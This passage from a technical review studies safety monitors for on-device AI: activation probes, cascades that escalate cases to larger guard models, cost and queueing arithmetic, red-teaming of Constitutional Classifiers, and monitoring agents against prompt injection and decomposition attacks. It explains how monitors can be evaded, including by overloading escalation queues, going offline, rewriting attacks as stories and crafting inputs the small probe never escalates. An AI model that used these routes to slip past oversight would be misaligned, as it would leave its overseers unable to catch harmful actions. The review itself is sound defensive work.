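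For most monitors, the combination worked better than either part alone, which suggests that the two parts make different mistakes. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama monitor gave the same AUROC as running that monitor on every case. The exception was the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which the combination nearly matched with much less compute.

Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell at the boundary between the two groups. On a phone where 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous, the median request is harmless, and the larger monitor would run on the wrong cases. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this selection rule for real use. A deployed system would need to send the larger monitor the cases with high scores instead.

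Certain words also caused errors. The probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Humour, ethical-sounding language and harmless text around a dangerous request sometimes lowered the score. Training the probe further on examples from the setting where it will run helped considerably. Adding 32 examples improved it, and with enough of them it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers did not give the language-model monitors the same extra training.

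### Long inputs and other changed conditions

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's cloud model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, then tested them under conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, including long inputs. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with the harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

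Their chosen design combines attention with a moving window. A small network first reduces each token's activations to 100 numbers. The probe then computes an attention score over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the rest of the text can't dilute a harmful passage. On a model as wide as Llama-3.2-1B, the design would need about 0.2 million weights.

| Detector | Attacks missed, very long inputs | False alarms, very long inputs | Attacks missed, long conversations | Attacks missed, rewritten as stories |
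|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Windowed attention probe | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

The column for long conversations covers attacks that emerge over several turns. The moving-average probe looks best there, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

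The windowed probe largely solved the problem of long inputs. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs also worked, missing only 1.3% of attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. Neither method reliably caught attacks that had been changed in other ways. The windowed probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over a conversation and two-fifths of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

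Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini service. Local inputs are far shorter than 900,000 tokens, so dilution will be milder, but in the earlier example a few thousand tokens were enough to cause it.

### What carries over to local devices

A probe saves computation on any device because it avoids processing the text a second time. How well it detects danger depends on the task model, and most of the evidence comes from models much larger than those that run on phones.

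Cunningham and colleagues also measured how large a guard a probe can match, relative to the size of the task model. If their ratio held for a 3-billion-parameter phone model, a probe would match a guard with about 60 million parameters. That is roughly the size of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' DistilBERT classifier, which is already fast on a desktop processor. The probe would still save time and memory, but far less than in a data centre. A copied last layer would match a guard with about 750 million parameters, which is a more useful saving on a phone.

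Smaller models probably also have less informative activations. McKenzie and colleagues found that AUROC fell from 0.916 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 0.887 on the 8-billion-parameter one. But *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a probe with 12.6 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B still reached an F1 of 82.7 on BeaverTails, close to the 84.4 of the much larger WildGuard.

Tests on task models below 4 billion parameters are rare. Elesedy and colleagues ran one as a side experiment. They trained only an output layer on top of the unchanged task model, effectively a probe on the last layer.

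| Task model | Harmful cases caught | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 30% |

These results are from BeaverTails-30k, the dataset the probes trained on, so they may be worse on other data. With false-positive rates this high, a phone could use such a probe only to select cases for another monitor. A different layer or a stricter threshold might lower those rates. The probes get only somewhat worse as the model shrinks from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion. Asking the small models whether a conversation was harmful worked much worse than using probes. The 3-billion-parameter model answered yes for 99% of the safe cases.

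A probe also needs access to the model's activations. An app that uses a phone's built-in model normally sends a request and gets text back, so only the company that runs the model can add a probe. A developer who ships an open model can change the software to output the activations, but a model compiled for an NPU may need recompiling first. Next-token scores are a partial substitute if the software exposes them. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) describes a detector that uses only the scores for the first token of the reply, where words such as "Sorry" score higher after a toxic prompt. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of toxic prompts in one dataset, compared with 5% for Llama Guard. The detector relies on the task model's tendency to refuse, so it would probably do poorly with a model that has weak safety training.

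Phone models also change often, and a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. To test whether old probes still work on new versions, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. A probe measures activations only along its own direction, and safe and unsafe prompts stayed well separated along it.

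A developer may therefore not need to retrain a probe after every update, but should still test it, because AUROC does not show whether the old threshold still gives the same false-positive rate. Tsatsos did not test a probe trained at full precision on a quantized copy of the same model, although quantization is the change a phone developer is most likely to make. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that only sounded harmful, so they were responding partly to alarming language.

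A probe also depends on the model it monitors. If someone has tampered with the task model so that it becomes harmful when quantized, the same tampering could change the activations the probe uses. A separate guard avoids this risk.

Probes suit a clinic's server better than a phone. The server can run an open model with 8 billion parameters or more, the range that most of these studies cover, and the clinic can choose software that exposes the activations. The clinic also decides when to update the model, so it can check the probe on its own labelled examples before staff start using the new version.

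## Cascades that send only selected cases to a larger monitor

A small monitor that raises too many false alarms to block requests by itself can select which requests a larger monitor should check. Selecting fewer requests saves more compute, but the cascade misses any dangerous request that the small monitor doesn't select.

### The algorithm and its cost

For each request or action, the device follows these steps:

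1. Run the small monitor and compute a score for how much the case needs a second check.
2. If the score is below a threshold, accept the small monitor's verdict and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the large monitor on the same case.
4. Use the large monitor's verdict, or a weighted average of the two monitors' scores.

If the small monitor costs c₁ per case, the large one costs c₂, and the escalation rate is e, then

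mean cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The cost can be time, energy or money. Running the large monitor on everything would cost c₂ per case. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, derives the break-even point from this. The cascade is cheaper only if

e < 1 − c₁/c₂

On the Ryzen desktop processor that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, their DistilBERT classifier took 24 milliseconds and their Qwen guard took 128. Running the classifier first and sending only selected cases to the guard would take less time on average than running the guard on every case, provided that fewer than 81% of cases were sent on. At 10%, the cascade would average about 37 milliseconds per case.

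*CT0* (2026) describes three cascades for security work and reports timings for each on the same GPU. These timings can be used to check the formula. The predictions below use the measured times of the individual stages.

| Task | Cases escalated | Small stage alone | Large stage alone | Cascade, predicted | Cascade, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7 of 1,000 | 61 ms | 635 ms | 65 ms | 65 ms |
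| Agent risk | 21 of 236 | 81 ms | 568 ms | 132 ms | 133 ms |
| Java code review | 89 of 251 | 111 ms | 616 ms | 329 ms | 335 ms |

The slowest cases improve much less, because an escalated case goes through both stages. The code-review cascade cut the mean time by 46% but the 95th percentile by only 8%, from 951 to 877 milliseconds. Memory use doesn't follow the formula either, because both monitors stay in memory however rarely the large one runs, unless the device loads the large one on demand.

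A cascade also has to escalate enough cases to stay accurate. Ahuja gives an example where the small model is wrong 40% of the time, the large one is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator accepts 2 percentage points more error than the large model alone would make. Even a perfect router, which escalates only the small model's mistakes, must escalate about 35% of cases, so the cascade saves compute only if the small model uses less than 65% as much as the large one. A random router must escalate about 94%, which lowers that limit to about 6%. Ahuja counts all errors equally, but a missed payment fraud is usually worse than a needless warning.

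### An unsafe case that the small monitor clears is lost

Suppose the cascade blocks a request only when both monitors flag it. Then

recall = share of unsafe cases escalated × share of those that the large monitor catches

If the small monitor escalates 90% of unsafe cases and the large one catches 95% of those, the cascade's recall is 85.5%. Even a perfect large monitor would raise recall only to 90%, because the small monitor never sends it the other 10%.

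The two monitors' false-positive rates also multiply, which is the main attraction of this design. If the small monitor flags 5% of harmless requests and the large one confirms 4% of those, the cascade wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests. When unsafe requests are rare, the share of requests sent to the large monitor is roughly the small monitor's false-positive rate. Lowering the small monitor's threshold to miss fewer unsafe requests therefore makes the large monitor run more often.

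These products must use the large monitor's error rates on escalated cases, which can differ from its rates on an ordinary test set. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) notes that changing a threshold changes both how many cases reach the next stage and how hard they are. Of Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' two guards, DistilBERT caught 77% of harmful prompts and Qwen caught 71%. A cascade that required both to flag a prompt would catch 55% if their errors were independent, but could catch anywhere from 48% to 71% depending on how much their errors overlap.

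Developers can also build a cascade that escalates the cases the small monitor clears. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this screening, in which a flag from either monitor blocks the case, and distinguishes it from confirmation, which escalates flagged cases and requires both flags. Under screening, the small monitor's recall no longer limits the cascade's recall. But a small monitor that flags 1% of requests would escalate the other 99%, so screening saves almost no compute when danger is rare. The paper also criticises an earlier implementation for combining the compute figure from confirmation with the detection figure from screening, which no single cascade could achieve together.

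A compromise is to send only uncertain cases to the larger monitor. Without a second check, the cascade blocks cases that the small monitor scores very high and clears those it scores very low. It therefore misses unsafe cases that receive very low scores from the small monitor.

Such confident mistakes can be common when an attack is new. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested cascades that check web traffic for attacks. They set the threshold of one small monitor, the 149-million-parameter encoder ModernBERT, to escalate 5% of harmless requests. When its training data included path traversal, an attack that manipulates a file path to reach private files, the monitor escalated 99.8% of those attacks. When they left path traversal out, it escalated only 50 to 81% over ten training runs. It gave 37 to 60% of these attacks a probability below 5% of being an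 attack, so a rule that escalates uncertain cases would have missed most of those too.

The same limit on recall applies to web requests and chatbot prompts. Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks of each type at the same 5% setting. However, their training data may have included these attacks, and Clef, with 27 billion parameters, is too large to run on a phone.

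### When escalated cases arrive too fast

A low average cost does not guarantee that the large monitor can keep up. If λ cases arrive each second, a share e of them escalate, and each takes s seconds, then each second brings λ × e × s seconds of work. A monitor that handles one case at a time can do at most one second of work per second, so it needs

λ × e × s < 1

If an agent performs 2 steps a second and a large monitor needs 2 seconds per case, then at an escalation rate of 26% the monitor receives 2 × 0.26 × 2 = 1.04 seconds of work every second. The queue grows by 0.04 seconds of work every second, so after ten minutes a new case waits 24 seconds before its check begins. *StepShield* (2026) reports an escalation rate close to 26% for agent steps.

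A load just below 1 is still too high. If escalated cases arrive at random moments and each takes exactly s seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait, with ρ for the load:

mean wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

| Escalation rate | Load | Mean wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.50 | 1 second |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4 seconds |
| 23.75% | 0.95 | 19 seconds |
| 26% | 1.04 | Grows without limit |

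These waits apply only if new cases keep arriving while earlier ones are in the queue. A single agent that stops for each verdict can't build up a queue and slows down instead. In the example, the average step would take 0.5 + 0.26 × 2 = 1.02 seconds, so the agent would run at about half its original speed. A queue forms when an agent continues before the verdict arrives, or when several agents or users share one monitor.

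On a phone, the large monitor may also share a processor with the small one and the task model, so the work of all three counts towards the limit. If the small monitor takes 0.1 seconds on the same processor, the load in the example rises from 1.04 to 1.24, not including the task model.

An attacker can overload the large monitor. Kisielewicz and colleagues added meaningless parameters to harmless web requests, and Clef escalated 97% of them. At that rate, the load in the example would be 3.9. The device would then need a limit on the queue and a rule for cases that exceed it. A rule that lets those cases through would let the attacker bypass the large monitor.

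### Uncertainty and trained routers

The simplest way to choose cases is by the small monitor's uncertainty. If its probability of danger is p, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when the small monitor gives a 50% probability that a case is unsafe, so a rule that escalates cases with entropy above 0.5 bits selects those with a probability between about 11% and 89%. This rule works poorly with the overconfident guard models described earlier. It also doesn't account for the accuracy of the large monitor, which may be no better on the cases where the small one is uncertain.

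In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead train a router to find cases where the large guard would help. Their small guard is Llama Guard 3-1B and their large one is Llama Guard 3-8B. They run both on labelled examples and mark an example 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. The router is a small network that learns to predict this mark from the small guard's last-layer activations, which the device has already computed. Few examples get a 1, so they use a language model to paraphrase each example seven times for more training data.

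On WildGuardMix, a set of prompts and replies with safety labels, a perfect router would send only 5.3% of cases to the large guard. This would raise F1 from 0.67 to 0.81, above the 0.71 that the large guard scores alone. The trained router performs well below this. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks. Routing F1 measures how well a method selects the cases where only the large guard is right.

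| Method | Routing F1 | Safety F1 | Time for 1,699 prompts on an Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | Not applicable | 0.672 | 11 s |
| Escalate by entropy | 0.346 | 0.739 | 31 s |
| SafeRoute | 0.505 | 0.755 | 25 s |
| Large guard alone | Not applicable | 0.750 | 51 s |

SafeRoute sent 19.7% of cases to the large guard and matched that guard's average score. Lee and colleagues published these results after correcting an input-formatting error and rerunning every experiment. The guards ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and processed eight prompts at a time, so the times do not carry over to a phone. The large guard also would not fit on the 8-gigabyte phone in the earlier example, because its weights take about 4 gigabytes at 4-bit precision and only 3 gigabytes are available. A clinic's server could hold both guards.

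F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show which of the two the large guard improved. On the 1,699 prompts, the large guard caught 65% of the harmful ones and the small guard caught 69%, but the large guard's alarms were more often correct. SafeRoute caught 68%, so its higher F1 score came from fewer false alarms. When Lee and colleagues used Granite Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter guard from IBM, as the large guard, the cascade caught 87%. A designer who wants to catch more attacks should therefore compare the two guards' recall before pairing them, because a larger guard from the same family may not have higher recall.

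### Predicting the benefit of a second opinion

SafeRoute learns only whether the large guard would correct a mistake. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, predict how much the large monitor would improve the score. For an input x with correct label y, they define the delegation value as

v(x, y) = P_large(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

Each term is the probability a monitor assigns to the correct label. Replacing the probe's score with the large monitor's would help if the value is positive and do harm if it is negative.

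They give two examples. In one, the probe correctly rated a routine wrist-scan report as low-stakes, with a score of 0.05, but the large monitor scored it close to 1. The delegation value is therefore about −0.95, and escalating would have introduced an error. In the other, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe confidently rated this low-stakes, while the large monitor correctly rated it high-stakes, so the delegation value is close to +1. McKenzie and colleagues' rule, which escalates the cases nearest the middle of the probe's ranking, escalated the scan report but not the car question. Pona and colleagues' method did the opposite.

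The device can't calculate v for a new request, because the correct label is unknown. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict v from the same activations as the safety probe. A case escalates when this prediction exceeds a threshold, which they choose as follows:

1. On one part of a held-out dataset, measure the escalation rate and the performance of 100 candidate thresholds. Discard any threshold that another one beats on both.
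2. On a separate part, test the remaining thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. A threshold passes if its escalation count is low enough to reject, at the 10% level, the hypothesis that its true rate exceeds the budget. Stop at the first failure.
3. Of the thresholds that pass, use the one with the best measured performance.

The test leaves a safety margin. With about 555 test cases and a 35% budget, a threshold passes only if it escalates roughly 32% of the cases or fewer. The procedure guarantees with at least 90% confidence that the true average escalation rate is within the budget. With a 30% budget, the chosen threshold exceeded the budget in 3 to 4% of 500 random splits of the data.

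Pona and colleagues tested the cascade on four sets of high- and low-stakes conversations, using activations from Llama-3.2-1B. The large monitor was Gemma-3-27B, which is far too big for a phone. At a 35% budget, their method scored 4.0 points higher on AUROC and 2.8 points higher on accuracy than McKenzie and colleagues' rule. Their method also decides each case as it arrives, whereas the other rule has to rank a whole batch of cases, which a phone with one user doesn't have.

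The method helped even when the second monitor was worse than the probe. In this test, the second monitor was Llama-3.2-1B itself, prompted to judge the conversation. On average, replacing the probe's score with this monitor's made predictions worse on all four datasets. But the monitor was right in some cases where the probe was wrong. At a 35% budget, the delegation-value probe found enough of these cases to beat the uncertainty rule by 4.4 points on AUROC and 6.6 points on accuracy. With a larger budget, it still escalated only about 35% of cases because further calls did not help, while the uncertainty rule always used its full budget.

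This may be the more useful result for phones, because the second monitor was the same model that supplied the activations. If that model is also the task model, the cascade needs almost no extra memory for weights, although the model must process the text again for each escalated case. In a separate experiment with simpler probes, escalating 30% of cases to this weak monitor raised accuracy from 70% to 78%.

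The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration data, but an attacker can send inputs that don't. High-stakes cases are also far rarer on a phone than in these test sets, so a developer would have to choose the threshold again on real traffic. The developer can test a threshold against the budget without safety labels, just by counting escalations, but needs labels to choose the threshold that performs best.

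The budget also limits only the average rate. Suppose an agent takes 2 steps a second and each escalated check takes 1 second. At an average escalation rate of 35%, the load is 0.7. If the agent then opens a suspicious website and every step escalates for a minute, the load rises to 2 and the monitor ends the minute with a one-minute backlog. The long-run average can still be within the budget, so the device needs a separate limit on bursts.

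Pona and colleagues' method can also minimise escalations while meeting a minimum accuracy. With a target of 80%, it fell short in 5.6% of 500 trials, compared with 43.6% for simply choosing a threshold that met the target on the held-out data. However, it required more than twice as many escalations (45% against 21%), and in about a third of trials it found no threshold it could certify.

Some cascades don't use a second language model. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small probe followed by a larger one, with fewer than a million parameters in use on average. It monitors diffusion language models, which revise a whole reply over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. A case goes to the larger probe when the small probe's score stays close to its decision boundary for several steps.

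This cascade performed about as well as a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3-1B on data like its training set. It scored an F1 of 72 to 75 on ToxicChat, which it had not trained on, compared with 80 for Llama Guard. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could write inputs that never make the small probe uncertain, so the larger probe would never run. The memory saving would suit a phone, but the task models they tested have 8 to 16 billion parameters.

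### COGNIT-Guard saved NPU calls rather than time

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) built a cascade split between a CPU and an NPU. The CPU compares a prompt's word frequencies with those of stored examples and then runs a set of decision trees. If the resulting verdict has at least 70% confidence, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise, the cascade sends the prompt to a 322-million-parameter encoder on the NPU.

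The hardware was an Intel Xeon server processor and a Huawei Ascend 910C. The Ascend is a data-centre NPU with 64 gigabytes of its own memory, so its timings can't be used to estimate those of a phone's NPU.

In a live test, the CPU settled 123 of 130 queries in an average of 38.9 milliseconds. The other seven took 89.5 milliseconds, made up of 38.9 on the CPU, 28.8 to pass the query to the NPU and 21.8 on the NPU itself. The mean for the cascade was therefore

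0.946 × 38.9 + 0.054 × 89.5 = 41.6 milliseconds

The NPU alone took 21.8 milliseconds. On these figures, the cascade cut NPU use by 95% but almost doubled the mean time. No threshold could have made the cascade faster on average than the NPU alone, because the CPU stage was slower than the NPU model. The break-even formula gives 1 − 38.9/21.8, which is negative. The slowest 5% of queries took at least 76 milliseconds in the cascade and at least 23 on the NPU alone.

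However, the 21.8 milliseconds cover only the model's run on the NPU. If a live service that used only the NPU also needed 28.8 milliseconds to pass each query along, it would take about 50.6 milliseconds, and the cascade would be 9 milliseconds faster. Chen did not measure such a service, so whether the cascade lost time depends on how much of that overhead a better design could remove.

Chen also reports a mean of 14.3 milliseconds from an offline calculation, which is too optimistic for live use. The calculation assumes that the CPU has already processed the text, and the arithmetic gives 14.3 only if escalated queries skip the CPU stage. Including the time for both stages for those queries, as Chen's own formula does, gives about 17.8 milliseconds.

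The live cascade got 129 of 130 queries right and raised no false alarms on 48 harmless ones. With so few harmless queries, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 6 or 7%. The CPU classifier's accuracy fell to 53% on a broader set of Chinese safety questions, so in other settings it might misclassify many cases with high confidence and not send them to the larger monitor.

Saving NPU calls can still be worthwhile if a phone's task model runs on the NPU, because a small CPU monitor that handles most cases leaves the NPU free for the task. Before copying this arrangement, a designer should measure how long each stage takes on the actual phone.

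### Constitutional Classifiers++, the best-tested cascade

Anthropic's cascade protects its cloud models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two versions, and the cost formula accounts for the difference between them. In the earlier version, the small monitor was a language model that cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Per exchange, in units of the large monitor's cost, that comes to

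0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small monitor accounted for 77% of this compute, so a better large monitor or a lower escalation rate could have saved little. Anthropic replaced the small monitor with a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic. Total compute fell eightfold, to about 0.055.

For escalated exchanges, the system takes a weighted average of both scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the large monitor, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

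People have attacked this cascade more than any other covered here. Red-teamers, people hired or rewarded to break a system, spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on all the target questions. The earlier version had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, a rate that would give about 1.7 in 198,000. Finding only one therefore suggests that the large saving in compute did not make the system much weaker, but it does not show that the new version is harder to break. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks in the earlier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

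The arithmetic would still be favourable on a phone. Beside a 3-billion-parameter task model, a 1-billion-parameter guard that reads 5.5% of exchanges adds less than 2% to the computation. But a local device lacks several conditions that Anthropic relies on:

- **Memory for a guard that rarely runs.** Anthropic's large monitor stays loaded on servers that many users share, whereas an idle guard on a phone takes memory from one user's task model.
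- **A large task model to probe.** Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a large model, and using fewer layers made it worse. Elesedy and colleagues' simple probe on a 3-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged 33% of safe cases. At that escalation rate, the guard would add about 11% to the computation.
- **Traffic from many users.** Anthropic could measure the escalation rate on a month of live traffic. One phone produces too few dangerous cases to show whether a threshold is right, and collecting data from many phones raises privacy concerns.
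- **Attackers without the weights.** The red-teamers had to send their attempts to Anthropic's servers. Someone with a copy of an open local monitor can test attacks against it offline, as often as they like.

The system also covers a narrow range of subjects, so its low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a cascade for payments, private data and prompt injection would raise as few false alarms.

### Where an escalated case can go

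The cost of the second check depends on where it runs, and so does the amount of private data that leaves the device.

| Destination | Main cost | Data that leaves the device | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another processor in the device | Memory, battery and heat | None | Yes |
| The organisation's server | Server capacity and a short network delay | Escalated cases, within the organisation | Only if the local network works |
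| The cloud | Network delay and a fee per call | Escalated cases, to an outside company | No |
| The device's user | Attention | None | Yes |
| A remote reviewer | Salary and a long delay | Escalated cases | No |

Running the guard on another local processor is the most private choice and avoids the network, but it does not add memory, so the guard has to fit beside the task model or load when needed. The 12-second cold start that Tummalapalli and colleagues measured on a Raspberry Pi with a Hailo NPU would be tolerable before a bank transfer but not before every click. Ahuja treats computation on owned hardware as almost free, which makes nearly any cascade worthwhile. That is reasonable for the monetary cost of using a server someone already owns, but each check on a phone still uses battery.

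An organisation can run a larger guard on a server that many users share. Suppose each member of staff sends one request a minute, 10% of requests escalate to the guard, and each check takes 2 seconds. A server that checks one case at a time would reach its limit at 300 people, and about 150 people would keep the load at a comfortable 50%. An email with planted instructions could still overload the server if it reached every inbox at once.

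The strongest monitors run in the cloud. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) describes a way to decide which inputs a local model can handle without the cloud. The method calibrates this decision so that, on average, the local model's answers meet the cloud model's standard of reliability in a chosen share of cases. The tests covered image recognition, real-time decisions and question answering, but not safety monitoring.

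Sending only selected cases to the cloud greatly reduces the data that leaves the device, but those cases may be the most private. A monitor that looks for high stakes will tend to select payments, health questions and personal messages. An attacker could also plant alarming text in a web page to make the device send a private screen to a server. The device can reduce this risk by removing names and account numbers before it sends a case, provided the large monitor can still judge the case without them.

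A person can use information that no monitor has, such as whether the user really meant to pay a new supplier, but people are slow. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds per case and an agent takes 2 steps a second, the reviewer can keep up with an escalation rate of at most 1.7%. Kisielewicz and colleagues note that analysts may be unable to review even 5% of harmless traffic. When the researchers limited escalation to 0.1% of harmless traffic, the ModernBERT monitor escalated only 6% of the path traversal attacks missing from its training data. A remote reviewer therefore suits rare cases that can wait, while the phone's own user can confirm an occasional payment or message.

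### What happens offline

If the large monitor is on a server, the device needs a rule for handling flagged cases when it loses the connection. A cascade deliberately sets the small monitor's threshold low, so the device can't treat its flags as final verdicts. Blocking the 20 to 40% of harmless cases that McKenzie and colleagues' probe might pass to the large monitor would make the assistant close to useless, and allowing every flagged case would remove the protection.

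A better fallback gives the small monitor a second, stricter threshold for offline use. If the device is offline for a share o of requests, then

recall = (1 − o) × online recall + o × offline recall

Suppose the full cascade catches 85.5% of unsafe requests and the small monitor alone catches 43% offline, as McKenzie and colleagues' best probe did at a 1% false-positive rate. If 10% of requests happen offline, overall recall is about 81%, provided unsafe requests are no more likely when the connection is down. But a user who wants harmful output can switch on aeroplane mode so that only the small monitor, with its 43% recall, checks the request.

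When the large monitor is unreachable, the fallback should depend on the action, as with a timeout. Holding a message or payment until the monitor is available again does little harm, because many such actions need the network anyway. Deleting files and unlocking a door can be done offline and may be impossible to undo, so they need the user's confirmation or a local guard that loads on demand. If a chatbot's user has already read a harmful answer, a check after reconnecting can only record what happened.

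## Monitoring agents that act on a device

An agent's monitor has to check every action before the agent takes it, and the evidence it needs can be many steps old. For example, whether a payment is safe may depend on a phone number that the agent read in a message several screens earlier. A monitor that sees only the current screen can't detect that the payment is going to the wrong recipient.

### The cost of rereading the history

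The obvious solution is to show the guard the whole history at each check. If a task has N messages of L tokens each, then

reading each message once = N × L

rereading the history at every message = L × (1 + 2 + … + N) = L × N(N + 1)/2

A guard model that reads each message once in a task of 40 messages, each 500 tokens long, processes 20,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole history with each new message, it processes 410,000, and doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples that total. Zhang and colleagues measured a 2-billion-parameter guard reading about 1,000 tokens a second on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a recent phone chip. At that speed, the guard would spend 20 seconds per task reading each message once, or nearly 7 minutes if it reread the history each time.

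Keeping the key-value cache between checks reduces the total the guard must process to 20,000 tokens, as it does for a reply checked in pieces, but a cache of that length takes about 0.57 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the guard sees only the current message and the five before it, it processes 112,500 tokens without the cache. The cache helps less in this case because the start of the text changes whenever the oldest message drops out.

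Pramod and colleagues give a more general cost model:

cost = r × tokens read + w × S × tokens written

Here the token counts cover all the checks in a task, and S is the number of verdicts the monitor samples and averages at each check. In the cloud, r and w are the prices of reading and writing one token, but on a phone they can be the seconds each takes. The Snapdragon wrote about 30 tokens a second, so writing one token took as long as reading about 33. Pramod and colleagues averaged five samples per check for most of their monitors, which would multiply the writing time by five on a phone.

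Written reasoning is even harder to justify. Requesting step-by-step reasoning in four of the monitoring prompts for decomposition attacks made the monitors' output 38 to 113 times as long. AUROC rose by at most 0.036 with one model and fell by up to 0.024 with another. In one case, output grew from 241 to 16,727 tokens per transcript, which would increase the generation time on the phone from 8 seconds to over 9 minutes.

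A longer history can also make a small monitor less accurate. Qwen3.5 models of different sizes judged the agent's latest action, and the table shows the share of attacks each caught with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| Model size | Injection, current message only | Injection, whole history | Decomposition, current message only | Decomposition, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 59% | 46% | 69% | 78% |
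| 4 billion | 60% | 73% | 73% | 90% |
| 9 billion | 62% | 88% | 70% | 93% |
| 27 billion | 75% | 99.8% | 84% | 95% |

The 27-billion-parameter model did much better with the full history, but the 2-billion-parameter model caught fewer injections with it. On a phone, using the full history could therefore take more compute and give less protection. Both were general models following a prompt, and training a small model specifically as a guard might change the result.

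### When the warning comes

A monitor needs to warn before the harm is done, but not so early that it interrupts legitimate work. To score timing, Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each transcript, from the message where the agent first commits to something harmful to the message where it carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript, a user leads an agent through a phishing scheme in small steps. The agent drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

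Gemma 4 26B caught 94% of decomposition attacks when it judged each action against the whole history, but its first flag fell inside the window for only 43%. Nearly all the other first flags came too early. The 43% figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. When they set it in advance on 500 random splits of the harmless transcripts, the average was 26%. For injection attacks, 95% of first flags fell inside the window, because the harm begins abruptly when the agent obeys the planted instruction.

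An early flag is not always a mistake. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, two flagged steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis. Stopping a deliberate fraud at the draft is arguably better than waiting, so the window score understates how useful these monitors are against a malicious user. The score is a fairer measure when the user is honest and the danger comes from a web page. On most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28 to 48% of cases in which the agent was about to refuse the harmful request.

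*StepShield* measures detection timing for coding agents. It counts a detection as timely if the first flag comes at the harmful step or within the next three steps. The table gives results on 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Detections that were timely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, checking every step | 95% | 6% | 89% |
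| Cascade of the two | 76% | 44% | 40% |

The patterns did no better than flagging a random step, which would be timely 24% of the time. They fired five steps before the harm on average, because they matched commands that also appear in ordinary code.

Text patterns need almost no memory or processor time, which makes them attractive on a phone. In the cascade, they decide any step on which they are confident and pass the rest to the language model. This escalated 25.8% of steps and cost 74% less than running the language model on everything. But the patterns were often wrong when confident, and those steps never reached the language model. A local cascade could limit the harm from these errors by letting the patterns escalate a step but never block one, although it would then escalate more steps.

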